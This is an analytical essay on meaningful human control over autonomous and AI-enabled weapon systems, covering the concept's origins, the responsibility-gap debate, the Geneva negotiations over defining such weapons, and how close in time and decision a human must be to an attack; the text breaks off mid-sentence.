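# Criteria for Meaningful Human Control over Military AI Subsystems

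## What meaningful human control means and where the idea came from

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for weapons under which people, rather than computers, should keep enough control over a weapon to be morally responsible for the force it applies. The British disarmament group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, during a debate over weapons that select their own targets. Diplomats, lawyers, engineers and philosophers have since used it. Nearly all of them accept that some human should control a weapon, but they disagree about what that person has to know, do or be able to stop. The question gets harder as software takes over more of the tasks that make up an attack.

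### Weapon systems and their parts

The debate over meaningful human control concerns weapon systems. A weapon system consists of one or more weapons together with the equipment, software and people needed to use them. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, the American defence analysts Horowitz and Scharre (2015) count the launching platform, the sensors, the targeting process and the communications links as parts of the system, even when they are on different vehicles. A subsystem, or component, is a part with its own task, such as tracking an object, identifying it, guiding a missile or carrying the signal that aborts an attack.

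When a fighter pilot shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range, sensors and processors supply everything the pilot knows about the target, the pilot decides to fire, and a computer on the missile steers it toward the target. Horowitz and Scharre regard the pilot as clearly in control, even though machines do most of the work before and after the decision.

Some of these tasks, called the critical functions, determine what the weapon attacks. They are usually listed as identifying, selecting and engaging a target. An autonomous weapon system performs these functions itself, selecting and engaging targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. The philosopher Nathan Wood adopts this definition from the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross. He notes in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) that it covers purely mechanical devices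 as well as ones that run on AI, so not all autonomous weapons are futuristic.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions, which a human may accept, change or reject. A person still has to take the last step in an attack, which in principle clearly separates these systems from autonomous weapons, but the difference can shrink in practice. The legal scholar Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, calls a weapon "effectively autonomous" when its operator has too little time to evaluate the target, its military significance and the likely side effects of hitting it.

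Military writers sort these arrangements by the human's place in the "loop", the cycle that runs from detecting a target to attacking it. With a human in the loop, someone must act for each engagement. The British government said in 2012 that its Reaper drones released no weapon without a command from the flight crew. With a human on the loop, the system engages targets by itself and a person can override it. At least 30 countries had defensive systems of this type by 2015, according to Horowitz and Scharre, mostly to stop missiles and rockets that arrive too fast for people to answer one by one. The crew sets the rules, switches the system on, watches it and can switch it off. With the human off the loop, nobody can guide or override the weapon after launch.

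Terms like "in the loop" describe only a person's position in the process. Horowitz and Scharre borrow a thought experiment to show why this is a problem. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. This person is in the loop for every shot but knows nothing about what the shots hit or why.

### How Article 36 came to the phrase

The idea of human control over weapons predates 2013. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, records that experts meeting in Berlin in 2010 warned of the loss of human control, and that the US Department of Defense used the phrase in a 2012 directive. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" because of a dispute with the British government.

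In March 2013 a junior defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described a hypothetical drone that searches an area and reports possible targets to a supervisor, and said it was "only a small technical step" from there to a drone that fires based on its own sensor data. The note added that this would be legal, provided the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war.

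Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) was a reply to both statements. A human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, the group pointed out, so a promise of "human control" with no qualifier rules out almost nothing. It asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, and it named three requirements:

- Information: the operator and those planning the attack need to know enough about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects the weapon will have there.
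- Action: a human operator has to start the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

The phrase "individual attacks" is important here. One attack may include several objects, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of target, context and effects. The group did not treat all automation as illegitimate. It acknowledged that ship-mounted anti-missile guns already fire by themselves, and that their defenders argue they are legal because operators understand the sensors and limit where and for how long the guns run. It wanted the government to spell out such limits.

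Heather Roff, a researcher who began working on the concept in 2014 with Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, credits him with coining the phrase. In *Magnifying human confusion*, a 2024 essay for CERL, a University of Pennsylvania centre on ethics and law, she recalls that he privately called it a "political concept", meant to get states to negotiate a ban. In May 2014 states held their first expert meeting on the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and many of them welcomed the idea as a basis for discussion. The talks have continued under that treaty in Geneva, where the wording has since changed to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

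Two years later, Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer's indication, without clearly understanding what is happening, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. They left everything between these two cases open for negotiation, and treated the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needed a definition.

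Roff understands control as the processes and rules by which people govern the use of force. She writes that the phrase "meaningful human control" never required physical control over a weapon, because nobody has ever had that. Even a slinger can't control a stone once it leaves the sling.

### The worry about responsibility

The phrase addressed a concern philosophers had raised some years earlier. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible only for what they control. This works well enough for a normal machine, because the operator can learn from the manual what it will do. The operator is therefore responsible for the machine while it runs as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for defects.

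Matthias then imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from experience which terrain it can cross, and that drives into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer chose a suitable algorithm and implemented it correctly, but the vehicle took that route because of data it gathered after landing. No one had enough control over the vehicle's behaviour to deserve the blame. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, where a system causes harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

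Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, moved the problem from a lost rover, which costs only money, to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers the designers, the commanding officer and the machine, and finds none of them a satisfactory defendant. The more autonomous the system, the weaker its designers' and commanders' link to what it does, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow also objects to simply holding the officer responsible for everything, because officers would then sometimes bear full responsibility for actions "over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

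Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He argues that fighting justly requires someone who can bear responsibility for each death, because the enemy's life is worth at least that much and the relatives deserve an answer. He grants that a human who approves every use of lethal force would avoid the dilemma for a while, but he expects the pace of battle to remove that human from the decision.

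Sparrow's aircraft acts for its own reasons, which is far beyond what present weapons can do, and he sees no new ethical problem in weapons that merely find their way to a target. But the accountability gap does not depend on such a machine. Horowitz and Scharre describe a weapon that meets every legal requirement when it works, then malfunctions and hits the wrong target, one that no human chose. They cite a real case from 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. They rank this gap first among the motives for demanding meaningful human control.

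International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, sets the standards for judging a strike, and three of its rules come up constantly. Distinction requires attackers to tell lawful targets, such as combatants, from unlawful ones, such as civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to minimize civilian harm.

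None of these rules mentions human control. Some writers therefore treat meaningful human control as a way of designing and using weapons so that people can obey the existing rules, while others want it to be an additional requirement, which a weapon could fail even if it met all three. Crootof doubts that either version would close the gap, because international criminal law punishes only wilful acts. If a trained and well-informed operator deployed a thoroughly tested weapon and it did something unforeseen and terrible, no one would have acted wilfully. Her objection concerns criminal liability and leaves open whether someone could be morally responsible, which is what the philosophers were asking.

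### Why critics called the phrase empty

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a definition the phrase could become an "empty platitude" that only seems to settle the matter. Crootof showed how easily this might happen. Three states could sign the same declaration even if one took meaningful human control to mean that a human approves every action of the weapon, another that a human can veto its actions, and a third that humans wrote the program. Several states complained at the Geneva talks that the concept was "too vague, subjective and unclear".

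Article 36's requirements also drew objections. The legal scholar Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that IHL already obliges attackers to gather the information in question, that requiring a positive human act for each attack gives up the speed for which militaries want autonomy, and that accountability comes after the attack and so has no effect on how the system behaves. A supporter of the requirement could accept her point about speed and still think the human act is worth the delay. Her point about accountability is weaker, because people who expect to answer for an outcome tend to act differently beforehand, and Roff and Moyes included accountability partly for that reason.

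There is a case for leaving the term vague, since states often agree on a broad principle first and work out its content later, as Crootof observes. The law already forbids weapons that cause "unnecessary suffering", for example, without defining the term. But someone has to supply the content eventually, and Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, thinks that more than a decade of talks has failed to do so. He writes that for some people "meaningful human control" still means a hand on the trigger, while for others it includes an engineer who coded part of the targeting software years before. He adds that a user can have every means of control, including a kill switch, and be under no obligation to use it.

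### Three questions about control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe several ways a person can be involved in a system without meaningfully controlling it. The person may be able to influence some parts of the system but not others that matter more morally. They may also lack the information or options to do anything useful, like the person who presses a button when a light bulb comes on. Even someone whose deliberate actions make a substantive causal contribution may lack meaningful control if they cannot respond appropriately under the circumstances or do not appreciate what the system can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose that the system should respond to the relevant human reasons and facts (tracking) and that its outcomes should be traceable to at least one person with the proper understanding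 (tracing).

An invented case from Trabucco illustrates the difficulty. Developers write the software that sets the limits of a drone's behaviour, and a campaign planner later authorises the drone to strike in remote areas. In one such area, the drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that the vehicle will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. With one second left, the drone fires without an answer and kills six noncombatants.

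The operator was the human nearest to the attack, but the planner's decision, made long before, allowed the drone to fire. This raises the question of proximity, or how close a human's decision must be to an attack, in time, in space or in the chain of decisions, for that human to control it.

Control may also depend on causal contribution, meaning how much difference a person's action or choice makes to the outcome. The operator's hesitation changed nothing. The planner and the developers each did something necessary for the strike to happen, though none of them picked out this vehicle. It is unclear how large a contribution must be to count as control, or whether size is the right thing to measure.

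If the operator instead has a veto that works, the drone waits for an answer, but its software still decides what looks like an enemy vehicle, and the operator cannot check that decision. The operator has partial control, over the release of the weapon but not over the identification on which everything else depends. The loop vocabulary cannot express the question this raises, which is whether control over some subsystems can amount to control over the weapon when other subsystems also shape what it does.

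## Which components of a weapon system are critical

When an operator controls only some of a weapon's subsystems, how much that matters depends on what the others do. Few people object to a computer adjusting a missile's fins in flight, but many would object to a computer deciding whether a dot on a radar screen is a bomber or an airliner. Diplomats and lawyers have tried for more than a decade to define the difference. Their answer affects which components a state has to review before using a weapon and which ones a person has to control.

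### The Red Cross list

In 2014 the International Committee of the Red Cross introduced the idea of critical functions to single out the automated functions of weapons that raise special legal or ethical concerns. Modern weapons also automate navigation, flight control, communications, self-diagnosis and much else, most of which raises no such concern. The Red Cross first listed the critical functions as "acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) traces later versions of the list. In 2015 the Red Cross grouped most of these functions under "selecting", which included searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. In 2019 the states meeting in Geneva listed identifying, selecting and engaging. They dropped identifying in May 2025 and restored it that December.

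Identification begins when a sensor, such as a radar or camera, picks an object out of the background and tracking software follows it. Identification software then compares the object's features with a target profile, a stored description of a kind of target such as a particular type of rocket launcher. In Geneva, "identify" now usually means this scan-and-match step, but Sari finds four other meanings in the record. Some delegates mean only detection. Others mean confirming that a weapon has found the one object its crew sent it to hit, or the work people do beforehand to build the profiles. Lawyers often mean the judgement that an object is a military objective, something the law allows an attacker to strike. People, not the matching software, make that judgement in advance, when they decide which kinds of object the profiles should describe.

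In the narrow sense, selecting means choosing which of the identified objects to attack. Target-assignment software does this when it ranks several hostile aircraft and assigns a missile to each. But military doctrine spreads the choice over many steps. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, the alliance's governing council approves the sets of targets that planners may consider, staff put candidates on a list, and reviewers check that each one is lawful. A commander then approves a ranked list, and just before firing, the crew confirms that the object in front of them is the one on the list. According to Sari, software already helps at every stage, but no existing system carries out the whole sequence.

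Engaging means carrying out the attack, and it is the least disputed of the three. The components that do this are the launcher, the guidance computer, the fuze and the seeker (the sensor in a missile's nose). A seeker can also select if it can switch from one object to another. The maker of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition, lets the user's rules determine whether the bomb may attack something else when it cannot find its assigned target.

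The Israeli Harpy drone shows how people and components divide these tasks. It flies to an area its operators have chosen, listens for radar emissions, compares each one with a library of hostile signatures, and dives on a match without further human approval. Sari splits the legal duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging the target's legal status, and identifying the specific object to attack. With the Harpy, people complete the third part before launch by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and setting how close a match must be. The drone's receiver and software carry out the other three parts, wholly or in part.

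This delegates fairly little, because the Harpy recognises a target by the same feature that puts it on the list, its hostile radar signal. Sari contrasts it with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 that searches an area for several kinds of vehicle. Its software has learned to recognise each kind by appearance, but the learned features are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. How well the operator's legal judgement applies to the object on the ground therefore depends on how good the proxies are. If the software also adjusted its own profiles, it would partly remake that judgement.

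Even old weapons are hard to classify. The Phalanx, a naval gun in service since 1980, searches for and detects targets, evaluates and tracks threats, fires, and checks whether it hit, all without operator input during the engagement. Britain told the Geneva meeting in 2018 that such a gun detects targets using parameters its controller has specified, but does not both detect and select them by its own reasoning. The Red Cross's 2015 definition, however, included detection in selection, so whether the gun's radar performed a critical function depended on the definition used.

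Sari thinks neither identification nor selection is ever fully automatic, even in an autonomous weapon, because people have always done some of both beforehand. He would return to the shorter phrase "select and engage" and let selection include identification. One reason is that, as several states noticed, if a weapon counts as autonomous only when it identifies, selects and engages targets alone, a designer can escape the definition by having a person approve whatever the machine proposes for one of those functions. He thinks it is more useful to ask which tasks people perform before they activate a weapon and which the weapon performs afterwards. That question works well for deciding what counts as an autonomous weapon, but the separate verbs are still useful for sorting components, since a radar that loses a track and a program that mislabels one fail in different ways and need different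 people to fix them.

### From "integrated" to "operating together"

The Geneva talks take place in a Group of Governmental Experts, whose Chair has circulated successive drafts called the rolling text. Its opening paragraph defines a lethal autonomous weapon system, and each version has had to specify how closely a component must be connected to a weapon to count as part of it.

An August 2024 draft covered systems that perform all three functions and also systems that only "support the accomplishment of these tasks". That phrase could have covered much decision-support software. The November 2024 draft dropped it and described the weapon as "an integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". In *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Article 36 warned that "integrated" could imply that all the functions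 must sit in one physical unit, whereas in practice they may be dispersed. A state could then argue that a drone is not an autonomous weapon because the computer that picks its targets is in a truck several kilometres away.

By December 2025, the phrase in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) had become "a functionally integrated combination". The June 2026 draft moved the adjective to describe the technological components instead of the combination. Adding "functionally" addressed Article 36's concern, because parts can depend on one another without touching. It also limited the definition's scope. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post for EJIL: Talk!, Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The station contributes to the weapon, but the battery can fire without the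 data, so the station isn't functionally integrated with it and falls outside the definition.

This wording lasted until the Group's final session. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting on 31 August, Mexico defended "functionally integrated" as essential because it showed that the parts need not be physically joined. That morning, according to the United Nations transcript, the United States had said that the term did not work for it and that the text should make clear that the system as a whole, rather than any single component, identifies, selects and engages targets. The Chair then replaced the term with "operate together", saying that this "ultimately conveys the same meaning" while avoiding words that delegations might understand differently.

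The Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

Sari doubts that the meaning stayed the same. He argues that functional integration is deliberate, because engineers normally design a launcher or a fire-control computer to make a particular weapon work. Things can operate together much more loosely. In a network of sensors and weapons, one sensor may supply the data that reveals a target today and a different one tomorrow, with an analytical engine somewhere in between. The components that make up the weapon system would then change with the circumstances, and it might not always be possible to tell in advance which ones they would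 be. He writes that paragraph 25, read literally, might cover a sensor or an analytical engine simply because it could contribute to an attack.

This literal reading goes slightly further than the grammar. In the adopted text, "is capable" describes the combination rather than each of its parts, which is close to what the Americans asked for. A weather station is therefore not an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25, but whether it is part of one remains open. Sari has the stronger argument on this question, because delegations supported the new wording for nearly opposite reasons. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, Israel welcomed it because "functionally integrated" had seemed ambiguous and potentially too broad. South Africa liked it, the same morning, because it suited weapons that work as part of a broader set of systems. Australia had said the day before that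 it did not understand the text as aimed at decision-support systems that pass information to an autonomous weapon. All three could accept the phrase despite holding incompatible views of its scope.

A statement the Chair made a few hours before the adoption supports the wider reading. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair said that the characterization depends on what a system can do, not on its design purpose or primary function. China had proposed limiting the characterization to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", and the Group declined. The Chair was speaking of whole systems, but the same reasoning makes it harder to argue that a coastguard radar falls outside the characterization merely because it was built to watch fishing boats.

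### Which components need a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of new weapons, means and methods of warfare in some or all circumstances. If a sensor network or an analytical engine is part of a weapon system, states may have to review it too, even though it is not itself a weapon. Sari thinks it is unclear whether anyone in Geneva intended this.

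National rules have so far tended to be narrow. Australian and Danish guidance includes the equipment, materials and delivery mechanisms that a weapon needs in order to function as intended. US Army regulations include the components "required for its operation". States disagree even about the vehicle that carries the weapon. The US Navy's handbook leaves it out of the definition, while Swiss rules extend the review to platforms that can deploy weapons. States are therefore unlikely to agree about systems further removed from the weapon, such as weather stations.

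The December 2025 draft offered a more workable test, under which states should review new systems and also any modification that significantly affects the identification, selection and engagement functions or the weapon's anticipated effects. Because the test is what a change does, it matters less where the weapon system ends. A retrained identification program would need a new review even if the hardware stayed the same, while a new weather station usually would not. Adding a single signature to a threat library is a harder case because it changes what the weapon may attack. An air force that updates its library every week can't hold a full legal review each time, but it could review the procedure for making entries instead.

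These provisions don't bind all states equally. Turkey, which is not a party to the Protocol, joined the consensus on the understanding that each state conducts reviews according to its own obligations.

### Three tests of what is critical

These disputes stem from three different tests of whether a component is critical. The Red Cross uses a function test, under which a component is critical if it identifies, selects or engages targets. Most national guidance uses a necessity test, under which a component is critical if the weapon could not fire without it. Sari reads paragraph 25 as implying an influence test, under which a component is critical if it can affect which object the weapon attacks. The tests give different results for three things that nearly every modern force uses.

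Decision-support software that labels vehicles in drone footage and recommends some of them as targets is critical if the criterion is function, because it identifies and perhaps selects targets, even though it is not itself an autonomous weapon. It is not critical if the criterion is necessity, because the crew could fire without it. If the criterion is influence, it is clearly critical. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) points out that decision-support software may fall outside every definition of an autonomous weapon while its use leads to a significant increase in civilian deaths. Laws aimed only at autonomous weapons would then not cover it.

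A threat library, the stored set of profiles against which a weapon compares what it senses, is hard to classify under the test by function. The library is data and performs no task, but the software identifies things by comparing them with it, so anyone who changes an entry changes what the software identifies. Under the test by necessity, whether the library is critical depends on the weapon. A Harpy could not pick a target without its library, while a crew whose weapon has a manual mode could still shoot at whatever they saw on the radar. Under the test by influence, the library is critical for both weapons.

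Navigation is not a critical function on the Red Cross list, and Conn and colleagues cite path planning as an example of automation that people generally find uncontroversial. But it is critical by the test of necessity, because a cruise missile cannot reach its target without it. Whether it is critical by the test of influence depends on the mission. If a missile's crew has fixed the coordinates, the route makes no difference to what the missile attacks. For a drone that patrols an area looking for matches, the route determines which objects it encounters. Conn and colleagues make a related observation that facial recognition may become more effective at hunting a particular person when it is combined with a sophisticated navigation system on a drone.

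They conclude that regulators should assess capabilities one by one and then in combination, much as aviation authorities do with aircraft. Developers would keep a database for each weapon, with an entry for every autonomous capability. Each entry would record the capability's intended uses, programming techniques, known risks, internal parts such as sensors and code, and external ones such as networks and user inputs. It would also list what people at each stage, from design to deployment, need to watch for. The database would cover the decision-support software and the patrol route, but it would require a lot of paperwork and would not by itself show which entries are most worrying.

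### A coastal air-defence battery

A hypothetical example makes the tests easier to compare. A coastal missile battery defends a port against aircraft and cruise missiles in airspace that airliners also use. Five of the battery's parts are relevant here.

A radar tracker detects objects and follows each one, recording its position, speed and heading as a "track". Identification software compares every track with a threat library and labels it hostile, friendly or unknown. Target assignment ranks the hostile tracks and proposes a missile for each. In the last few seconds of flight, the missile's seeker takes over and steers it onto an object. Until shortly before impact, an abort link can transmit a self-destruct order to the missile.

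Four people shape what these parts do. A software developer wrote the identification program, perhaps years ago and in another country. An officer updates the threat library, adding or removing profiles as intelligence comes in. A commander decides which sector the battery may fire into, during what hours, at what kinds of target, and how confident the software must be before it labels a track hostile. An operator at the console approves or refuses each proposed engagement and can use the abort link afterwards.

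| Component | By function | By necessity to firing | By influence on target choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar tracker | Only if detecting and tracking count as identifying or selecting | Critical | Critical |
| Identification software | Critical (identifies) | Not critical if the crew can fire manually | Critical |
| Target assignment | Critical (selects) | Not critical if the crew can fire manually | Critical |
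| Missile seeker | Critical (engages) | Critical, since the missile would miss without it | Critical if it can lock onto a different object |
| Abort link | Not critical | Not critical | Critical, though it can only spare a target |

The test by necessity works poorly here. If the crew can switch off the identification software and fire at a bare radar track, the software strictly has the same status as the weather station, even though it normally determines whether the operator sees an airliner or a bomber. The Australian and Danish wording softens this result, because a battery without identification hardly functions "as intended". But the test still determines only what belongs to the weapon, which is useful to a lawyer deciding what to review. It was never meant to identify where control over the target lies.

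The abort link, which lets a person call off a missile, is critical only under the test by influence. It doesn't identify, select or engage targets, and the missile can fly without it. Yet many people regard the power to call off a missile as a prime example of human control. A list of critical functions shows where a machine could do harm on its own, but it can easily leave out the parts that let a person prevent that harm.

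The weakness of the test by influence is that it has no natural stopping point. If the battery receives flight plans from civilian air traffic control, these can change a label from unknown to friendly, so the civilian computer that sends them becomes critical too. So does the power supply, since its failure could also affect the outcome. A tighter version of the test would ask whether a plausible change in a component's output would change which object the missile hits, given the battery's current setup. Under this version, the flight-plan feed is critical only if the software relies on it, and the weather station only if target assignment uses its data to rule out certain shots. Somebody would have to know how the parts are connected on a given day and check again when the connections change, which is a real burden in the shifting networks that Sari describes. But without this work, human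 control would leave out a component that determines who gets hit.

It is hard to say whether the battery is an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25. An operator approves every shot, which looks like human intervention. Subparagraph A also excludes a system when the people carrying out an attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. But if the battery also has an automatic mode for mass attacks, it can work without the operator, and capability is decisive under the Chair's statement. Czechia raised this concern at the final session and asked the Group not to include air defences that must react within seconds. It suggested considering both the technical architecture and what the crew and the machine each do in a given operation. The battery's classification would then depend on whether the automatic mode was on.

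With the mode off, the operator is the last person who can change what the missile hits. The developer, the library officer and the commander have already determined most of what appears on the screen, and none of them has to take part in the launch.

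## How close a human must be to the attack

A person can be close to an attack in time, in space or in the chain of decisions, and the person closest in one sense is often not the closest in another. The operator at the battery's console seems to be the closest in time, because nobody else decides as late.

### Time, space and the chain of decisions

Proximity in time depends on how long before the impact a person decides, and proximity in space on their distance from the target. Proximity in the chain of decisions depends on how many further choices, by people or software, come between the person's choice and the impact. Some philosophers also speak of how close a person's reasons are to what a system does, but that concerns responsiveness rather than distance.

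Suppose the battery's owners move the console to a headquarters 2,000 kilometres inland and connect it by a fast link. The operator is then far away but still decides seconds before each launch. The library officer might work in a van beside the launcher and add a profile to the threat library a minute before an attack. This officer is close in time and space, but the identification software, the target-assignment software and the operator all come later in the chain. If the commander switches the battery to automatic mode on Monday and it fires on Thursday, the commander made the last human decision three days before the attack.

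Physical distance alone does little to weaken human control. A drone crew on another continent can watch a target for hours and hold fire if a bus appears. Distance matters when it delays the signal, lets an enemy jam it or leaves the crew with a poor picture of the target area. In *Banning Autonomous Killing*, the legal scholar O'Connell worries about both physical and temporal distance, but she calls temporal distance "the critical issue".

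Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses an archer to explain why the time between firing and impact matters. An expert archer senses the wind and shoots during a lull, but a gust can still push the arrow off course. The archer's control over the arrow depends on how long it takes to land and what might change in the meantime, and a longer flight allows more to change. Similarly, if someone fires at a building and a child then walks into it, the shooter's judgement may still have been sound when they fired.

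### The demand for a near-time decision

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that people and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force until a human has determined, "in each and every case", that the force is morally and legally legitimate. He finds this requirement implicit in IHL, because distinction, proportionality and military necessity all call for human judgement. In his view, that human must also be trained and well informed, have enough time to deliberate and be accountable for the result.

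Asaro's demand that a human judge individual cases concerns timing less than the cases themselves, but it favors deciding close to the attack, because it is hard to judge a case before it arises. His demand for time to deliberate can favor deciding earlier. In Trabucco's hypothetical drone case, the operator was very close to the attack but had only fifteen seconds, which was too little time to think. Under Asaro's rule the drone should not have fired, and a military that accepts this rule must accept losing some targets.

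O'Connell wants a treaty under which a human being makes the decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact". Accuracy is not her main concern, because she thinks computers may well learn to do what experienced battlefield lawyers do now. But she thinks nobody can program conscience, common sense or intuition. She adds that killing is punishable by law only if there is a guilty state of mind, which a computer does not have.

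These reasons show that a human should decide, but not when. An officer who launches a weapon in the morning also has a conscience, and a court can punish that officer if the weapon kills the wrong people in the afternoon. O'Connell argues that hardly anyone would see meaningful human involvement in a killing that a programmer set up months or years before. She is replying to two military lawyers, Schmitt and Thurnher, who hold that humans never really leave the loop because they build and program the machines. She adds that the present system of accountability assumes people are close to the decision, and that nobody has shown it would work if they were not. Her argument is convincing for gaps of months or years, but it doesn't settle whether a decision made an hour before the attack is close enough.

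She does not set a maximum interval. She would let it vary with the target, and she would allow more automation in defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, provided they operate over the state's own territory or the high seas. But she would also apply the rule to some weapons that don't choose their own targets. People pick the target of an intercontinental ballistic missile, yet apparently nobody can call the missile back during the many minutes it takes to arrive, so she suggests that states might have to add a way to abort it. This could matter even though cities and silos don't move, because the reason for the launch could prove mistaken in those minutes, for example if the warning of an enemy attack turns out to be false.

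Heller (2023) objects that such arguments depend on an imagined soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, has no destructive emotions and always does what he intends. Decades of psychological research show that bias, fear, anger and exhaustion distort human decisions, above all in combat. Heller expects that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with IHL better than soldiers do. If he is right about soldiers, a decision taken calmly the day before may be better than one taken under fire, and requiring a decision close to the time of attack means relying on human judgement at its worst. But this does not answer O'Connell's point about accountability, and someone planning the day before can't see what is at the target during the attack, as a soldier on the scene could.

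### Planning as a form of control

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, takes nearly the opposite view to O'Connell's, arguing that machines do not need to be able to tell soldiers from civilians or weigh proportionality, because no rule of IHL requires weapons to do so. The law requires that the effects of a decision to attack be lawful, and people make that decision when they choose a weapon for a particular mission. An ICRC blog post, *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), similarly observes that the debate tends to cover only the operator and the weapon while the weapon is in use.

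Roorda uses NATO's six-phase targeting cycle as evidence. The first two phases produce the ranked list of approved targets. In the third, staff compare the available weapons, including an autonomous one, and reject any that can't achieve the intended effect or meet the legal standards against that target. The commander then assigns weapons to targets and sets limits whose strictness depends on how much the commander trusts the unit. In the fifth phase, the unit plans the attack in detail, considering factors such as the daily routines of nearby civilians, the time and direction of the attack and how fragments will spread, and then carries it out. Finally, staff assess the results for the next round. Roorda concludes that weapons which perform targeting tasks without direct human input may be lawful in many situations, if states follow similar steps and people still decide when and how to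 use the weapons under the conditions at the time.

That last condition brings Roorda closer to O'Connell than he first appears. It is easy to meet in what NATO calls deliberate targeting, where planners already know where a particular enemy vehicle is, but harder in dynamic targeting, where they have approved a type of vehicle and one turns up unexpectedly. By Roorda's account, NATO doctrine then requires someone to gather more data on that vehicle and a designated authority to approve the attack. A weapon that searches for vehicles of that type and fires by itself would skip the approval. The existing process therefore supports autonomous weapons less than it seems to, because it requires a late human decision when planners know least.

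In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue against a Dutch position that control in a "wider loop", which includes planning, can be enough. They find it unhelpful for dynamic targeting and deeply problematic where civilians are present. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) describes the underlying difficulty, which is that sensors and stored target profiles, not the planners, later determine when and where force will land.

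### The Chair's question

In May 2025 the Chair of the Geneva talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked governments whether compliance with IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance beforehand. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records the exchange.

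Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that direct control is not always necessary, and Germany expected people to exercise most control before the weapon selects a target. France wanted an operator who could monitor the weapon's reliability and, in some situations, switch it off where feasible. Russia also accepted indirect means but wanted each state to choose its own. Austria said that control is always needed, both in development and during engagement. It also said that "indirect" does not have to mean "earlier", since indirect control may just be control of a different quality. Mexico thought that a person should be able to intervene if the situation on the ground changes.

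Human Rights Watch accepted that absolute control is not required, but insisted that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". It gave proportionality as an example, since the expected civilian harm and the military advantage can both change quickly. Limits become less reliable the further in advance they are set. The group was also not satisfied with kill switches, because their usefulness depends on how much time the operator has to use them.

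Ireland suggested that weapons might need less direct control where there are few civilians, such as on the open sea. Human Rights Watch answered this kind of argument by pointing to cluster munitions. Their defenders often said that armies could safely use them against tanks in the desert, but armies that owned them then used them repeatedly in cities and towns. This history is a serious reason to doubt that states will keep to their own limits, and perhaps a reason to ban a weapon, but it does not show that a commander who keeps to those limits lacks control.

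### Wood's argument for control set in advance

Wood gives the most developed defence of such limits, arguing that a person can meaningfully control even an off-the-loop weapon. He calls definitions that require human involvement in every individual attack "bans in disguise", because they would also prohibit anti-missile systems that few people object to. They would have odd consequences for ordinary weapons too, since someone who fires long-range artillery or plants an anti-tank mine cannot intervene afterwards, and Wood thinks using these weapons is clearly not wrong in itself.

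Borrowing terms from Sean Welsh, he distinguishes the "firing loop", in which the machine applies rules, from the "policy loop", in which people write them. In his view control requires a human in the policy loop. The people there have several ways of narrowing what the weapon can do:

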